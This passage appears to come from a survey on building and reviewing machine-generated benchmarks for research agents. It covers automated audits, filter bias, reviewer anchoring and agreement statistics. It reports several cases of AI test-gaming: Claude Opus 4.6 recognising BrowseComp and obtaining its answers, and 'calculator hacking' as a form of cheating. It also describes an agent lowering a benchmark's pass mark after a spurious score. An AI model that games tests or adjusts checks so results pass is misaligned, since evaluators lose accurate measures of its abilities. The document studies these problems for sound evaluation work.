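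Recognizing a research benchmark can affect an agent's score more directly when the agent has web access. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the web-research benchmark BrowseComp during a test and obtained some of the benchmark's answers. Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in one set of results, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

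DRBench is open to the same problem because its agents can search the web and its tasks and files are public. An agent that looks up Lee's Market may find no sign that such a large supermarket chain exists, and it may also find the benchmark itself. Builders should block the pages that host the test and search the agents' logs for attempts to reach them. Models may also recognize EmailBench as a test, because its mailbox belongs to "Vince Kaminski", the name of a real Enron employee, and they have probably seen the Enron emails in training.

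Real requests make a test harder to recognize, but simulated software can still behave differently from real software. When Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release, their largest error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking": they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from using older conversations. A builder of enterprise tasks should therefore put as much care into the simulated applications as into the text of the files.

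A builder can still test the effect of recognition on a research benchmark fairly easily by running each task once as written and once with a sentence stating that it is a benchmark, then comparing recall, distractors and the quality of the advice. A clear difference would show that recognition affects the score. If there is no difference, the builder can't be sure that recognition is harmless, because the model may have recognized the test both times.

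## Automatic checks before people review

Reviewing drafts by hand is slow, so builders first remove the faults that a program or a language model can find. A program can test the format of every file for almost nothing, and a language model can compare a task with its answer key for a few cents, but finding out whether a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones can take hundreds of agent runs. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap checks first and the expensive ones only on drafts that pass.

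### Format, duplicates and contradictions

A format check confirms that each file opens, each question has an answer and each value has the right type. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* also compares every database column with its plan. If the plan allows 5% of the values to be missing and 30% are, the code that generated the data has a bug, and a question that filters on that column may have the wrong answer. Fractional answers need a stated tolerance, because an agent that rounds an average slightly differently shouldn't be marked wrong.

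Some test sets go little further than automatic checks. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,342 items about agents' decisions, such as whether to act, ask or refuse. They then checked the format, removed duplicates and ran a probe for "license leakage". An item labeled "ask" when the agent should plainly act would pass all three checks. They acknowledge that they have no human-calibrated subset and present the scores as a demonstration of their method, not as a ranking of models.

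Comparing texts can miss questions that test the same thing in different words. Yuan and colleagues therefore record which models answer each question correctly and measure how much these patterns differ between questions. When they varied the attributes in the generator's prompt, their measure of word variety rose from 7.1 to 8.3, but the average difference between patterns stayed at about 0.36, so the questions had become more varied only in wording. This check takes more computation than comparing texts because several models have to answer every question.

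Contradictions are easy to find when documents come from shared records. Era by Eon checks that every reference leads to an existing record and that every copied value equals its source, and rejects the database if either check fails. Contradictions are harder to find in free text. *OrgForge* (2026), a simulator of company documents, requires the same fact to appear consistently across documents but also requires facts to change over time, so a check has to use dates to tell a contradiction from an update. For files like those in DRBench, a program could at least confirm that each planted figure appears with the right quarter and leave the remaining comparisons to a model.

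### Events mentioned too early

WINSYN, the pipeline that writes months of project email, needs more checks because each stage builds on the one before. Sutradhar and colleagues follow each stage with a loop in which a model criticizes the draft against a list of requirements, a program decides whether the draft passes, and a model revises it if it doesn't. The critic has a different prompt from the generator and, where possible, runs separately, which reduces the risk of a model approving its own mistakes.

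The loops target several kinds of error:

- **Missing or invented events:** the project plan must cover every statement in the source story and add no claims of its own.
- **Future leaks:** the pipeline labels passages about later events, then checks that those events really fall outside the dates of the current project stage.
- **Impossible schedules:** tasks can't depend on each other in a circle, and the whole chain has to fit the available time.
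- **Broken handoffs:** if a task needs a risk register, some earlier task must list one among its outputs. A program can check this without a model.
- **Implausible staffing:** the plan must spread work reasonably and respect the reporting hierarchy.
- **Harmful distractors:** a model checks that a misleading email wouldn't change any stored answer.

The description of the loops doesn't include the number of errors each one caught, so it is hard to tell which loops are worth running. A loop can also end because it has used up its attempts. Builders should record these cases and send them to reviewers first.

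### Whether an agent can reach the answer

An answer can be correct even if an agent has no way to find it. Era by Eon calculates answers from a company's full records, but agents see those records only through simulated products. An audit program therefore rereads each audited fact through the interfaces and tools an agent would use and compares the result with the stored answer.

The audit caught a question that agents couldn't have answered, which required linking recorded calls in one product to customer contacts in another. The builders' code got the right answer by matching them on an internal record number. Agents couldn't do this, because the call system gives participants its own numbers and only the email address is visible in both products. The benchmark's questions now link calls to customers by email address.

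An agent may be able to read each fact but not enough of them to answer a question. In the benchmark's comparison of nine models, each run allowed 40 tool calls and 8,000 characters per response, or at most 320,000 characters. No model correctly calculated the median time to resolve a support ticket. The paper attributes such failures to the difficulty of collecting and summarizing many records, but the limits may also have contributed. A builder could test this by writing a program to answer the question within the same limits.

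### Models as auditors and test-takers

A language model can also check whether the parts of a task are consistent with each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. The team tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One task told agents to use a particular file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. Another asked for molecules in a chemical notation, but the grading script looked for drug names. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects in all. On another benchmark, auditing 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15.

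These audits produce false alarms and miss some faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks, a figure that includes any false alarms. In a separate test on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, they also gave the auditor records of agents' runs, and it found 14 of the 21 issues for which the maintainers had independently proposed fixes. Those 14 made up 58% of its findings on the same tasks, though some of the others may have been real faults that the maintainers missed.

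Another approach is to have several models answer the question and compare their answers with the key. Disagreement alone can't separate a wrong key from a hard question, but the pattern of disagreement can. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model matches the key:

probability = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

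Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates models. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the probability moves from *c* for weak models to *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, with *d* = 1 and with *d* = 0. With *d* = 0, the probability falls toward zero as ability rises. If that version fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

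They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, combining several strong models' judgments, classed 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as mislabeled. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key did nearly as well, at 91.5%, while counting all the models gave 73.5%. A builder can therefore get most of the benefit from a few strong models. But the 95% partly measures agreement between models, and models can agree on a wrong answer, as they did on SynthCorp's loyalty-member question.

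Land and Bikel read the flagged questions and found that the most common cause of the flags was a construction rule that marked an answer correct for meeting a formal requirement, even when another answer was better. Machine-drafted benchmarks rely heavily on such rules.

### Ten criteria for a generated benchmark

The checks so far mostly concern single items. Yuan and colleagues set out ten criteria that also cover the benchmark as a whole, and used them to compare their generator, BenchMaker, with benchmarks written by people. These are the results for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the generator:

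| Criterion | Measurement | Human | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: clear question, correct answer | LLM judge's score, adjusted for length | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| Alignment: tests the requested ability | LLM judge's score, adjusted for length | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| Lexical diversity | Entropy of word frequencies | 8.054 | 8.976 |
| Semantic diversity | Average distance between questions in an embedding model | 0.665 | 0.681 |
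| Knowledge diversity | Average difference in which models answer correctly | 0.349 | 0.403 |
| Difficulty control | Rank correlation between difficulty labels and models' error rates | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Difficulty boundary | Models' error rate on the hardest subset | 0.752 | 0.768 |
| Effectiveness | Correlation with models' scores on the human benchmark | – | 0.935 |
| Robustness | Correlation between scores after rewording the request | – | 0.986 |
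| Efficiency | Cost and time per question | "high" | $0.005, 0.42 minutes |

The first two measurements depend on a judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, which was biased. Yuan and colleagues tested it on the human-written MATH problems, which they assumed were all correct and relevant. The judge wrote longer analyses for harder problems, and longer analyses came with lower faithfulness scores and higher alignment scores. They corrected for this with a regression that separates the effect of the generator from that of the analysis's length. They then set the human benchmark's score to 1, so a generated benchmark can score above 1.

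A manual check of 80 randomly chosen questions gives a better idea of the error rate. Three had the wrong answer marked as correct and three had no correct option, so 7.5% were faulty. The judge flagged five questions, including only three of the six faulty ones. Because it missed half the faults, it can help reviewers decide where to start but can't replace them.

Yuan and colleagues argue that faulty questions don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking if both models score equally well on them. Land and Bikel's results suggest that this condition often fails, because stronger models are less likely to match a wrong key. Suppose that 20% of the keys are wrong and the stronger model leads by 5 points on the sound questions. If it matches 10% of the wrong keys and the weaker model matches 30%, the faulty questions cancel its lead, since 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.

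### Whether strong models beat weak ones

The most expensive check runs agents on the benchmark and compares the results with what builders already know about the models. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) use this check at Meta when building coding tests from real changes by the company's engineers. An agent gets the title and summary of a change, along with the code from before it, and writes its own version of the change. GPT-5.5 scores that version from 0 to 100 against the engineers' version.

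The models' pass rates must meet conditions that the paper calls quality anchors, which don't require anyone to label individual tasks. Each model's pass rate must be at least 5 percentage points higher than that of any model in a lower tier. For most of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the middle, and Opus 4.5 at the bottom. Every pass rate must also be between 10% and 85%, so that the test is neither too hard nor too easy. Builders who have repeated the runs can also limit how much the results may vary.

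If a candidate benchmark fails, an LLM agent diagnoses the problem and repairs it. In one case, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent switched to larger code changes, and the rates became 67% and 59%. When repairing a benchmark, the agent changes the choice of tasks first and the pass mark last. It leaves the grader and the expected order of the models fixed unless outside evidence shows they are wrong. Otherwise, it could make a benchmark pass by adjusting the measurement.

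Shahidi and colleagues then tested the anchors on benchmarks that they had deliberately broken. A trivial one, made of changes to at most five lines in a single file, failed because every model passed between 91% and 95% of the tasks. Five broken graders also failed:

| Broken grader | Models' pass rates | Condition failed |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the code with another task's solution | 0% | Difficulty and order |
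| Reads the agent's account of its work, but no code | 90–96% | Difficulty |
| Sees the code and the task, but no reference solution | 90–100% | Difficulty |
| Scores the code by its length | 54–65% | Order |
| Sets the pass mark at 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | Difficulty |

This test had only about 52 tasks, too few to measure 5-point gaps reliably, and the real grader failed the normal conditions too. The researchers therefore used a looser rule, which they set before the rescoring. The real grader passed under this rule, and all five broken graders failed.

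They also measured how often luck could produce the expected order. They treated one model, Opus 4.7, at four effort settings as four models and shuffled the labels within each task to remove any true order. In 20,000 simulations, at most 0.22% of single attempts passed, rising to 1.4% when a candidate had five attempts. The simulations drew new tasks at random, so they don't include the agent's deliberate repairs, which might produce a false order more easily. The researchers therefore tested the finished benchmarks on models the agent had never used. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%.

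Even so, Shahidi and colleagues call the anchors necessary but not sufficient. The agent repairs a benchmark until particular models rank in the expected order, so a benchmark could pass because of those models' quirks. The anchors also miss faults that lower every model's pass rate equally. Engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and found five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details that the task never mentioned. The grader that read only the agents' own accounts, and no code, still ranked every pair of models correctly. Only its high pass rates showed that something was wrong, and they would not have looked high if the pass mark had been 94.

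Ranking models in the right order also can't show which ability a benchmark measures, because stronger models tend to be better at many things, including side tasks such as navigating DRBench's office software.

People still need to check the results. During development, Opus 4.5 scored 0% on one benchmark because someone had entered an invalid model name. The repairing agent treated the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The benchmark was accepted, and the researchers later withdrew it. They now check that every model has run before interpreting its score.

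### What a filter model selects

Many builders use a model to choose individual items, which creates a different problem. Suppose a generator drafts 1,000 questions, of which 900 are sound and 100 have a wrong key. A filter model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and gives the same answer as the wrong key on 10% of the others. A second model has the same success rates but succeeds on partly different questions. It correctly answers 85% of the sound questions that the filter model gets right and 60% of those that the filter model gets wrong.

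| Questions kept | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty | Filter model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 100 | 10% | 73% | 73% |
| Filter model right | 720 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 84% |
| Filter model wrong | 180 | 90 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Both models wrong | 72 | 81 | 53% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping only the questions that the filter model answers correctly removes most of the errors, but it also removes the hard questions and gives the filter model a 16-point lead over an equally good rival. Keeping only the questions it fails makes the test harder but raises the share of faulty questions from 10% to 33%, or to 53% if both models must fail. It also raises the share of ambiguous questions, because a model can fail one by giving a reasonable answer that the key doesn't accept.

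Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 labeled photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition that people have relabeled twice. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the images that one older model failed, the figure was 28%, and among those that all 66 models failed, it was 61%. Only 11% of that last group were what a builder wants from such a filter: correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no model could name. Guo gives the relationship as

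share faulty after filtering = π × *c* / *f*

where π is the share of faulty items at the start, *c* is the share of those that survive and *f* is the share of all items that survive. In the invented example, keeping the filter model's failures gives 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.27, or 33%.

Text benchmarks that use such filters also contain many errors, but it is hard to tell how many the filter caused without a relabeled starting pool. Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, among the benchmarks that accept a question only if all current models fail it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed only 668 of the exam's questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. After the corrections, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separately reviewed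 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible answer.

Checking items before filtering may not be enough. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, started with 68,214 manually verified questions, removed duplicates and kept the 3,466 that four models failed. If 1% of the original questions still had wrong answer keys and 80% of those survived, about 16% of the final benchmark would have wrong keys (0.01 × 0.8 / 0.051). Both rates are assumed, but they show how filtering can magnify a small error rate. *SABRE* (2026), which also keeps the items a model fails, therefore requires people to verify every item after filtering. The same concern applies to DeepResearchEval, which removes tasks that a model can answer without searching.

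BenchMaker has a related weakness, because a wrong answer key can make a question look hard. It estimates difficulty by having the generator answer its own questions several times and counting how often the answers differ from the key. This count predicts difficulty much better than the generator's own ratings do (a correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.09). BenchMaker then uses the questions with the most mismatches as examples for writing harder ones. On MATH, its faithfulness score fell from 1.019 to 0.930 after Yuan and colleagues added the steps that increase difficulty. Copying faulty examples may explain part of that fall, though errors are also more likely in harder questions.

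It is safer to use model failures to decide what people should review first. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), all 19 models failed the same 18 of the 226 test cells for long software workflows. The paper treats these cells as needing investigation, because the failures can come from a faulty test or from the limits of current models. *DatBench* (2026) instead automatically discards any item that a judge model flags as ambiguous, mislabeled or unreadable, and accepts that this may remove some valid questions at the limit of what models can do.

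## How people check the drafts

Drafts that survive the automatic checks go to human reviewers. How many of the remaining faults they find depends largely on what the builders have them do, because calling a question realistic is a different job from trying to answer it. Reviewers usually get one or more of these tasks:

| Task | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among several drafts | Drafts that are clearly worse than the others | Faults that all the drafts share |
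| Edit a draft | Clumsy wording, wrong units, missing dates | Plausible errors, and facts that the draft should contain but doesn't |
| Accept or reject a draft | Nonsense, irrelevant facts | Plausible errors, ambiguity |
| Answer the item unaided | Ambiguous questions, wrong keys, evidence that isn't in the files | Mistakes that the reviewer and the generator both make |
| Spot-check finished files | Faults that recur in many files | Rare faults, and anything in the unread files |

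When reviewers choose, edit or accept, they start with a draft that looks finished and have to notice what is wrong with it. A reviewer who answers the item unaided can find a problem without suspecting one, by comparing their answer with the key.

The supplier fact from Lee's Market is that 85% of high-risk suppliers comply, "totaling 270 vendors". A reviewer could read this and pass it, but one who had to calculate from the email how many suppliers don't comply would have to ask what the 270 refers to. The answer is about 40 if 270 is the number of all high-risk suppliers, and about 48 if it is the number that comply.

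### What DRBench's annotators do

The three annotators of *DRBench* refine the company profiles and personas, pick the web page and the research question, and edit the facts. They only spot-check the finished files.

The published pipeline has no step where a person tries to answer the research question from the finished files. The full benchmark has roughly 1,000 files, about ten per task, so a spot-check probably leaves many of them unread. If the generator left a planted figure out of an unread file, or attached it to the wrong quarter, every agent would miss that fact and the item would simply look hard.

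The annotators also read the generator's short justification for each private fact before they judge it. For each distractor, the justification explains why the statement does *not* help.

This could matter most for the distractors. The prompt suggests training as an unrelated business area, but two of the Lee's Market tasks are about improving cybersecurity training, where a figure on how many employees finish their courses might well be useful. An annotator who has just read a note asserting that it isn't useful may approve the figure as a distractor, and an agent that sensibly reports it would then lose points. This is an inference from the prompts, and the annotators may have caught every such case.

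### How a suggestion changes the reviewer's answer

People's answers tend to shift toward the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. A control group saw only the excerpts, while other groups also saw labels from a language model, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

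People accepted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They also took longer, averaging between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt with suggestions and 54 seconds without, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference. They felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions.

The researchers then treated the majority's labels as the correct answers, as a benchmark builder would, and scored the language models against them. The models scored significantly better when the people had seen suggestions first, although the models' labels were the same. A score against an answer key reviewed this way partly measures agreement with the model that drafted the key.

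The labels in that experiment were matters of interpretation, so people's answers could easily shift. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a task with right answers. Its 2,784 participants checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. They believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers controlled which ones were wrong.

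Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong, and this extra work made them accept more wrong figures. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, ahead of any demographic factor. Skeptics caught more errors than people who favored automation.

Both findings apply to benchmark review. DRBench's annotators repair facts as well as judge them, so accepting a draft takes less work than rejecting it. A builder can remove this incentive to accept drafts by having one person flag faults and another fix them. The people who design a pipeline probably also think well of it, so they are a poor choice as its only reviewers.

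Anchoring can also be hard to detect. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers often judge reviewed labels by how well the reviewers agree, but reviewers who all start from the same suggestion will agree more, even when it is wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that model labels can lower people's accuracy when the model is mistaken.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for extracting information from historical documents, gives reviewers two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion. They can't accept both, so they have a reason to go back to the document. But if both models make the same mistake, there is no conflict to review. DRBench's annotators also see several drafts at once, but all come from the same prompt, so they are likely to share its faults.

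Nobody has measured anchoring among DRBench's annotators, and people who know the project may resist it better than crowdworkers do. A benchmark builder could test for it with little effort by hiding the justifications from half the reviewers and comparing acceptance rates. Hiding them from all reviewers until each has recorded a verdict would take no extra work.

### DRBench's quality study

The first version of the DRBench paper had 15 tasks, and five experts rated how well each question fitted its web page, company and supporting facts. The paper reports 75 votes, enough for only one per expert per task, so each vote must combine the three criteria in some way. Of the 75 votes, 72 were favorable. Twelve tasks had unanimous approval, and the other three had one negative vote each, for what the paper calls minor issues with specificity or the difficulty of the distractors.

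The later version has 100 tasks but the same 75 votes, so 85 tasks have none.

Even among the first 15, an approved task can have faults. Four of the five experts passed the traceability task at Lee's Market, one of the three tasks with a negative vote. Its answer key contains the ambiguous supplier count and a compliance date that the FDA had already announced it would postpone. The experts may have done their job well, because none of the three criteria covers whether a fact is still true or has only one meaning.

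Suppose, though, that the criteria had covered everything, that the 15 tasks had been a random sample of the 100, and that all 15 had turned out to be sound. Some of the other tasks could still be faulty. If *K* of *N* tasks are faulty, the probability that a random sample of *n* tasks contains none of them is

probability = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 16 faulty tasks out of 100, a sample of 15 would miss them all 5.8% of the time. With 17, it would do so 4.8% of the time. At 95% confidence, then, a perfect result on 15 tasks rules out 17 or more faulty tasks but not 16.

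| Tasks sampled at random, all sound | Faulty tasks that could remain among the 100 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 16 |
| 30 | 8 |
| 39 | 5 |
| 50 | 4 |

If reviewers find one faulty task in a sample of 30, the upper limit on faulty tasks rises from 8 to 13 out of 100.

The 15 DRBench tasks that people voted on were the earliest ones, not a random sample. The builders may have worked on them longest, so they could easily be better than the rest. They could also be worse, if the builders improved the pipeline as they went along. The votes therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of the other 85.

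### Rejection rates and agreement

*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how reviewers checked a benchmark that tests how well models write survey reports from a large set of papers. Language models drafted 322 tasks with their checklists. Six computer science experts screened and edited these, rejecting 60% and leaving 129. They then cross-checked the remaining tasks and rejected 26% of them, leaving 96.

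Zhang and colleagues name two common reasons for rejection. Some questions were so detailed that they gave away the items on the checklist. Some checklists contained a tick or a cross from a table without enough context for anyone to verify it. Both are faults of the pipeline as much as of individual tasks, so a builder who records such reasons can correct the pipeline's prompts.

The two rounds also allow a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks remain, using a method that ecologists apply to animals they trap and remove. The method assumes that each round catches the same share of the faulty drafts present. The first round removed 193 drafts and the second removed 33, so the first would have missed about 17% of the faulty ones (33 / 193). If the second round missed the same share, about seven faulty tasks remain among the 96. The real number could well be higher, because faults that survive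 one round are usually harder to see. It could also be lower, because the experts may have dropped some drafts that were dull rather than faulty.

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks from the MiroMind team, also reports agreement figures. An automated pipeline started with 180 candidate tasks. Three filters cut these to 50, and people then chose 35 of those by hand. The other 65 tasks are rewritten versions of the kinds of request people made while testing the company's own system.

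Three annotators with graduate-level research experience then independently judged a sample from each source. They decided whether each task was legitimate research and whether it needed a web search. The majority approved 94% of the tasks based on user requests and 90% of the automated ones. The annotators' agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. DeepResearchEval's seven experts, by contrast, unanimously approved only 9% of their tasks.

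The MiroEval paper reports unanimous agreement rates of 90% and 82%. A sample of 35 or fewer tasks can't produce both percentages, but a sample of 50 can. The annotators may have judged the 50 candidate tasks before the final selection, in which case the percentages don't apply to the finished benchmark. Alternatively, the percentages may count two judgments for each of 25 tasks.

Agreement and rejection rates measure different things. A kappa of 0.8 shows that the annotators applied the criteria consistently, but they could all have missed the same fault. Rejecting 70% of the drafts shows that review changed the benchmark, but not that another six experts would have rejected the same drafts. DeepSynth-Eval gives no agreement figure in its description of its human checks. DRBench gives no rejection counts, so readers can't tell whether its annotators discarded half of the drafts or none.

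### What kappa adds to a percentage

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the tasks. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept their own approval rate but decided at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

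*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents CAVE-Bench, a benchmark of 365 tasks that test whether an agent damages its own correct work after a false accusation. Claude Fable 5 wrote the tasks, and two people independently decided whether each was fit for release. They agreed on 340 of the 365 tasks (93.2%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.64. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement.

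Mao and colleagues don't break the decisions down further, but if the two reviewers rejected about equally many tasks, the numbers must have been close to these:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 314 | 13 |
| First reviewer rejects | 12 | 26 |

Of the 51 tasks that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 26. The reviewers agreed easily on the good tasks but only about half the time on the doubtful ones, which are the reason for having reviewers. The builders revised failed batches until they passed, so the disagreements didn't go straight into the release. But a single reviewer would have passed about a dozen tasks that the other rejected.

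DRBench checked its LLM judge against human verdicts on 264 facts. The two agreed 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.683. By the same calculation, chance agreement was about 73%.

If the judge and the people counted the same share of facts as found, that share was either about 16% or about 84%. The lower figure is more likely, because agents found few facts. The judge would then have credited about 43 facts, and people would have agreed with about 32 of those. They would also have credited 11 or 12 that the judge had missed. About a quarter of the judge's credits would be wrong, but the facts it missed would nearly offset them in the average recall.

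The published figures fit equally well with another pattern, in which all 23 disagreements go in the same direction. The judge could have counted 54 facts as found and people 31, or the reverse. Recall would then be nearly 9 percentage points too high or too low. That is a large error when most models in DRBench's comparison scored below 30%, although the models could still be compared if the error were the same for all of them. Publishing the four counts used to calculate the kappa would show which pattern is right.

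DRBench also compared its scores with human preferences on 11 tasks, chosen because they had fewer than eight facts each. Five annotators saw a fact from the answer key next to the statement the judge had matched to it from each of two agents' reports, or a blank where the judge had found no match. This design anchored the annotators to the judge's choices, so they could catch a bad match but not a missed one.

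Whether a kappa of 0.683 is good enough depends on how well people agree with each other on the same facts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes that comparison. According to *Modernizing Ground Truth*, at least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples, and the model is an acceptable substitute if it matches the group's consensus as well as an individual person does. DRBench's 264 facts would be more than enough if at least three people had judged each one.

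### What several rounds of review missed

Experts can miss serious faults in a benchmark even after checking it several times. ScienceAgentBench's tasks went through several rounds of review by its developers and nine subject-matter experts, yet the automated audit by Tu and colleagues later found the 12 confirmed defects. The audit may have missed others.

Tu and colleagues attribute such misses to what psychologists call solution fixation. People who have built a solution come to see its choices as obvious, so they don't notice when the instructions leave them out. Reviewing one part at a time makes this worse. In the task that named the wrong file of heart recordings, the instruction and the code each look fine on their own. The fault appears only when somebody compares them, or follows the instruction and gets a different result.

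BIXBench, a second benchmark in the same study, had similar problems. It has 205 bioinformatics tasks and was independently reviewed before publication. Experts later reviewed 50 of the tasks again and changed the question, the answer or both in 17. The new review came from Phylo, a company where several of the auditors work. When the auditors ran five language models on those 50 tasks, the models together identified 20 of the 24 faults the experts had corrected.

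DRBench could have the same kind of fault because its annotators check the question, the facts and the files at different stages. By the time they check the files, they know which article the question came from and which figures the answer should contain. An agent or a new reviewer wouldn't know either of these things.

### A review protocol

The evidence so far suggests dividing the work differently. The builders' own annotators can keep choosing and editing drafts, preferably without seeing the model's justifications. People who had no part in writing the tasks should then test the result by answering the questions themselves.

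Blind answering is easier for a benchmark like DRBench because the generator already writes a short question for every private fact, such as "What was Lee's Market's food waste reduction rate in Q2 2024?" The reviewer gets these questions and the finished files, but not the answers. A mismatch between the reviewer's answer and the answer key points to a missing figure, an ambiguous one or a reviewer's mistake, and someone can check the file to decide which.

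Before seeing those short questions, each reviewer should also read the research question and list the facts that a good report would need. If two reviewers independently list the same important fact that the key lacks, the key is probably incomplete. If neither lists a fact that is in the key, that fact may be there only because the generator happened to write it.

Planted errors measure how attentive the reviewers are. The builder takes some sound drafts, damages them in known ways and mixes them with the others. For DRBench, the damage could be an outdated deadline, a figure that differs between the key and the file, or a distractor that helps answer the question. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and also find 12 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same 75% rate, there were about 16 real errors to begin with, and about four remain.

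With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The true detection rate could be about 51% to 91%, so the drafts could have originally contained 13 to 24 real errors. The method also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so the best errors to plant are ones that reviewers missed in earlier projects. The builder has to keep a record of the planted errors and remove every one before release.

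Reviewers should write blind answers for a random sample of tasks drawn after all the editing is finished, because an earlier sample may not reflect the final benchmark. If the reviewers find faults and the builder fixes only those tasks, the tasks outside the sample are no better than before. The builder has to look for the same kind of fault in every task and then draw a new sample.

Finally, the builder should publish the number of drafts at each stage, how many the reviewers edited or rejected and why, the share of planted errors they caught, and the full table of agreements and disagreements. AgentPersonaBench does some of this by reporting that its reviewers returned about half of its candidates at least once. Recording these numbers from the start takes almost no extra work, and nobody can reconstruct them later.

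### What the review costs

DRBench's cost estimate of $1.50 to $3.50 per task leaves out reviewer time, even though people work at every stage of the pipeline. The estimate therefore can't support the paper's claim that the pipeline is significantly cheaper than writing or annotating tasks by hand.

The following estimate is for a benchmark of 100 tasks. All the times are assumptions, and a builder should replace them with measurements from a few trial tasks.

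| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and editing drafts | 100 tasks, 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Planting errors and reviewing the damaged drafts | 20 drafts, 45 minutes each | 15 |
| Blind answers | 39 random tasks, 2 people, 90 minutes each | 117 |
| Comparing the blind answers with the key | 39 tasks, 20 minutes each | 13 |
| Total | | 195 |

At $60 an hour, reviewers would cost $11,700 for 100 tasks, or $117 per task. DRBench's range implies $150 to $350 for the model calls on the same number of tasks, so the review would cost between 33 and 78 times as much. A cheaper generator would therefore make almost no difference to the total, and catching faults before reviewers see them would help more. Tu and colleagues' audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15, the price of a quarter of an hour of review, so an audit like this is an obvious first step.

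Some projects skip human review. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generated about 8,000 research tasks for training agents without human annotation, using models to refine the tasks and discard the inconsistent ones. Reviewing them by hand at 30 minutes each would have taken 4,000 hours. Training can tolerate some bad tasks because each one has little influence on the model, but in a test of 100 tasks, each faulty one can change the score by a point.

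A builder with only about 20 hours for checking should probably use them to collect blind answers to ten random tasks, one person per task. Ten tasks are too few to certify a benchmark of 100, since up to 24 could be faulty even if all ten were sound. But the check would almost certainly catch a fault that the generator repeats in half of its tasks.

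## Whether a test favours the model that wrote it

Reviewers check items one at a time, but a benchmark can be unfair to some models even when every item is sound. The model that drafted the items may score higher on them than it would on an equally hard test from another source. Researchers call this advantage self-bias. It matters whenever that model, or a closely related one, is also being tested, as in *DRBench*.

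### Measuring the advantage

A high score on a model's own test doesn't show self-bias, because the test may be easy for every model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a set of reference models that take the same tests:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

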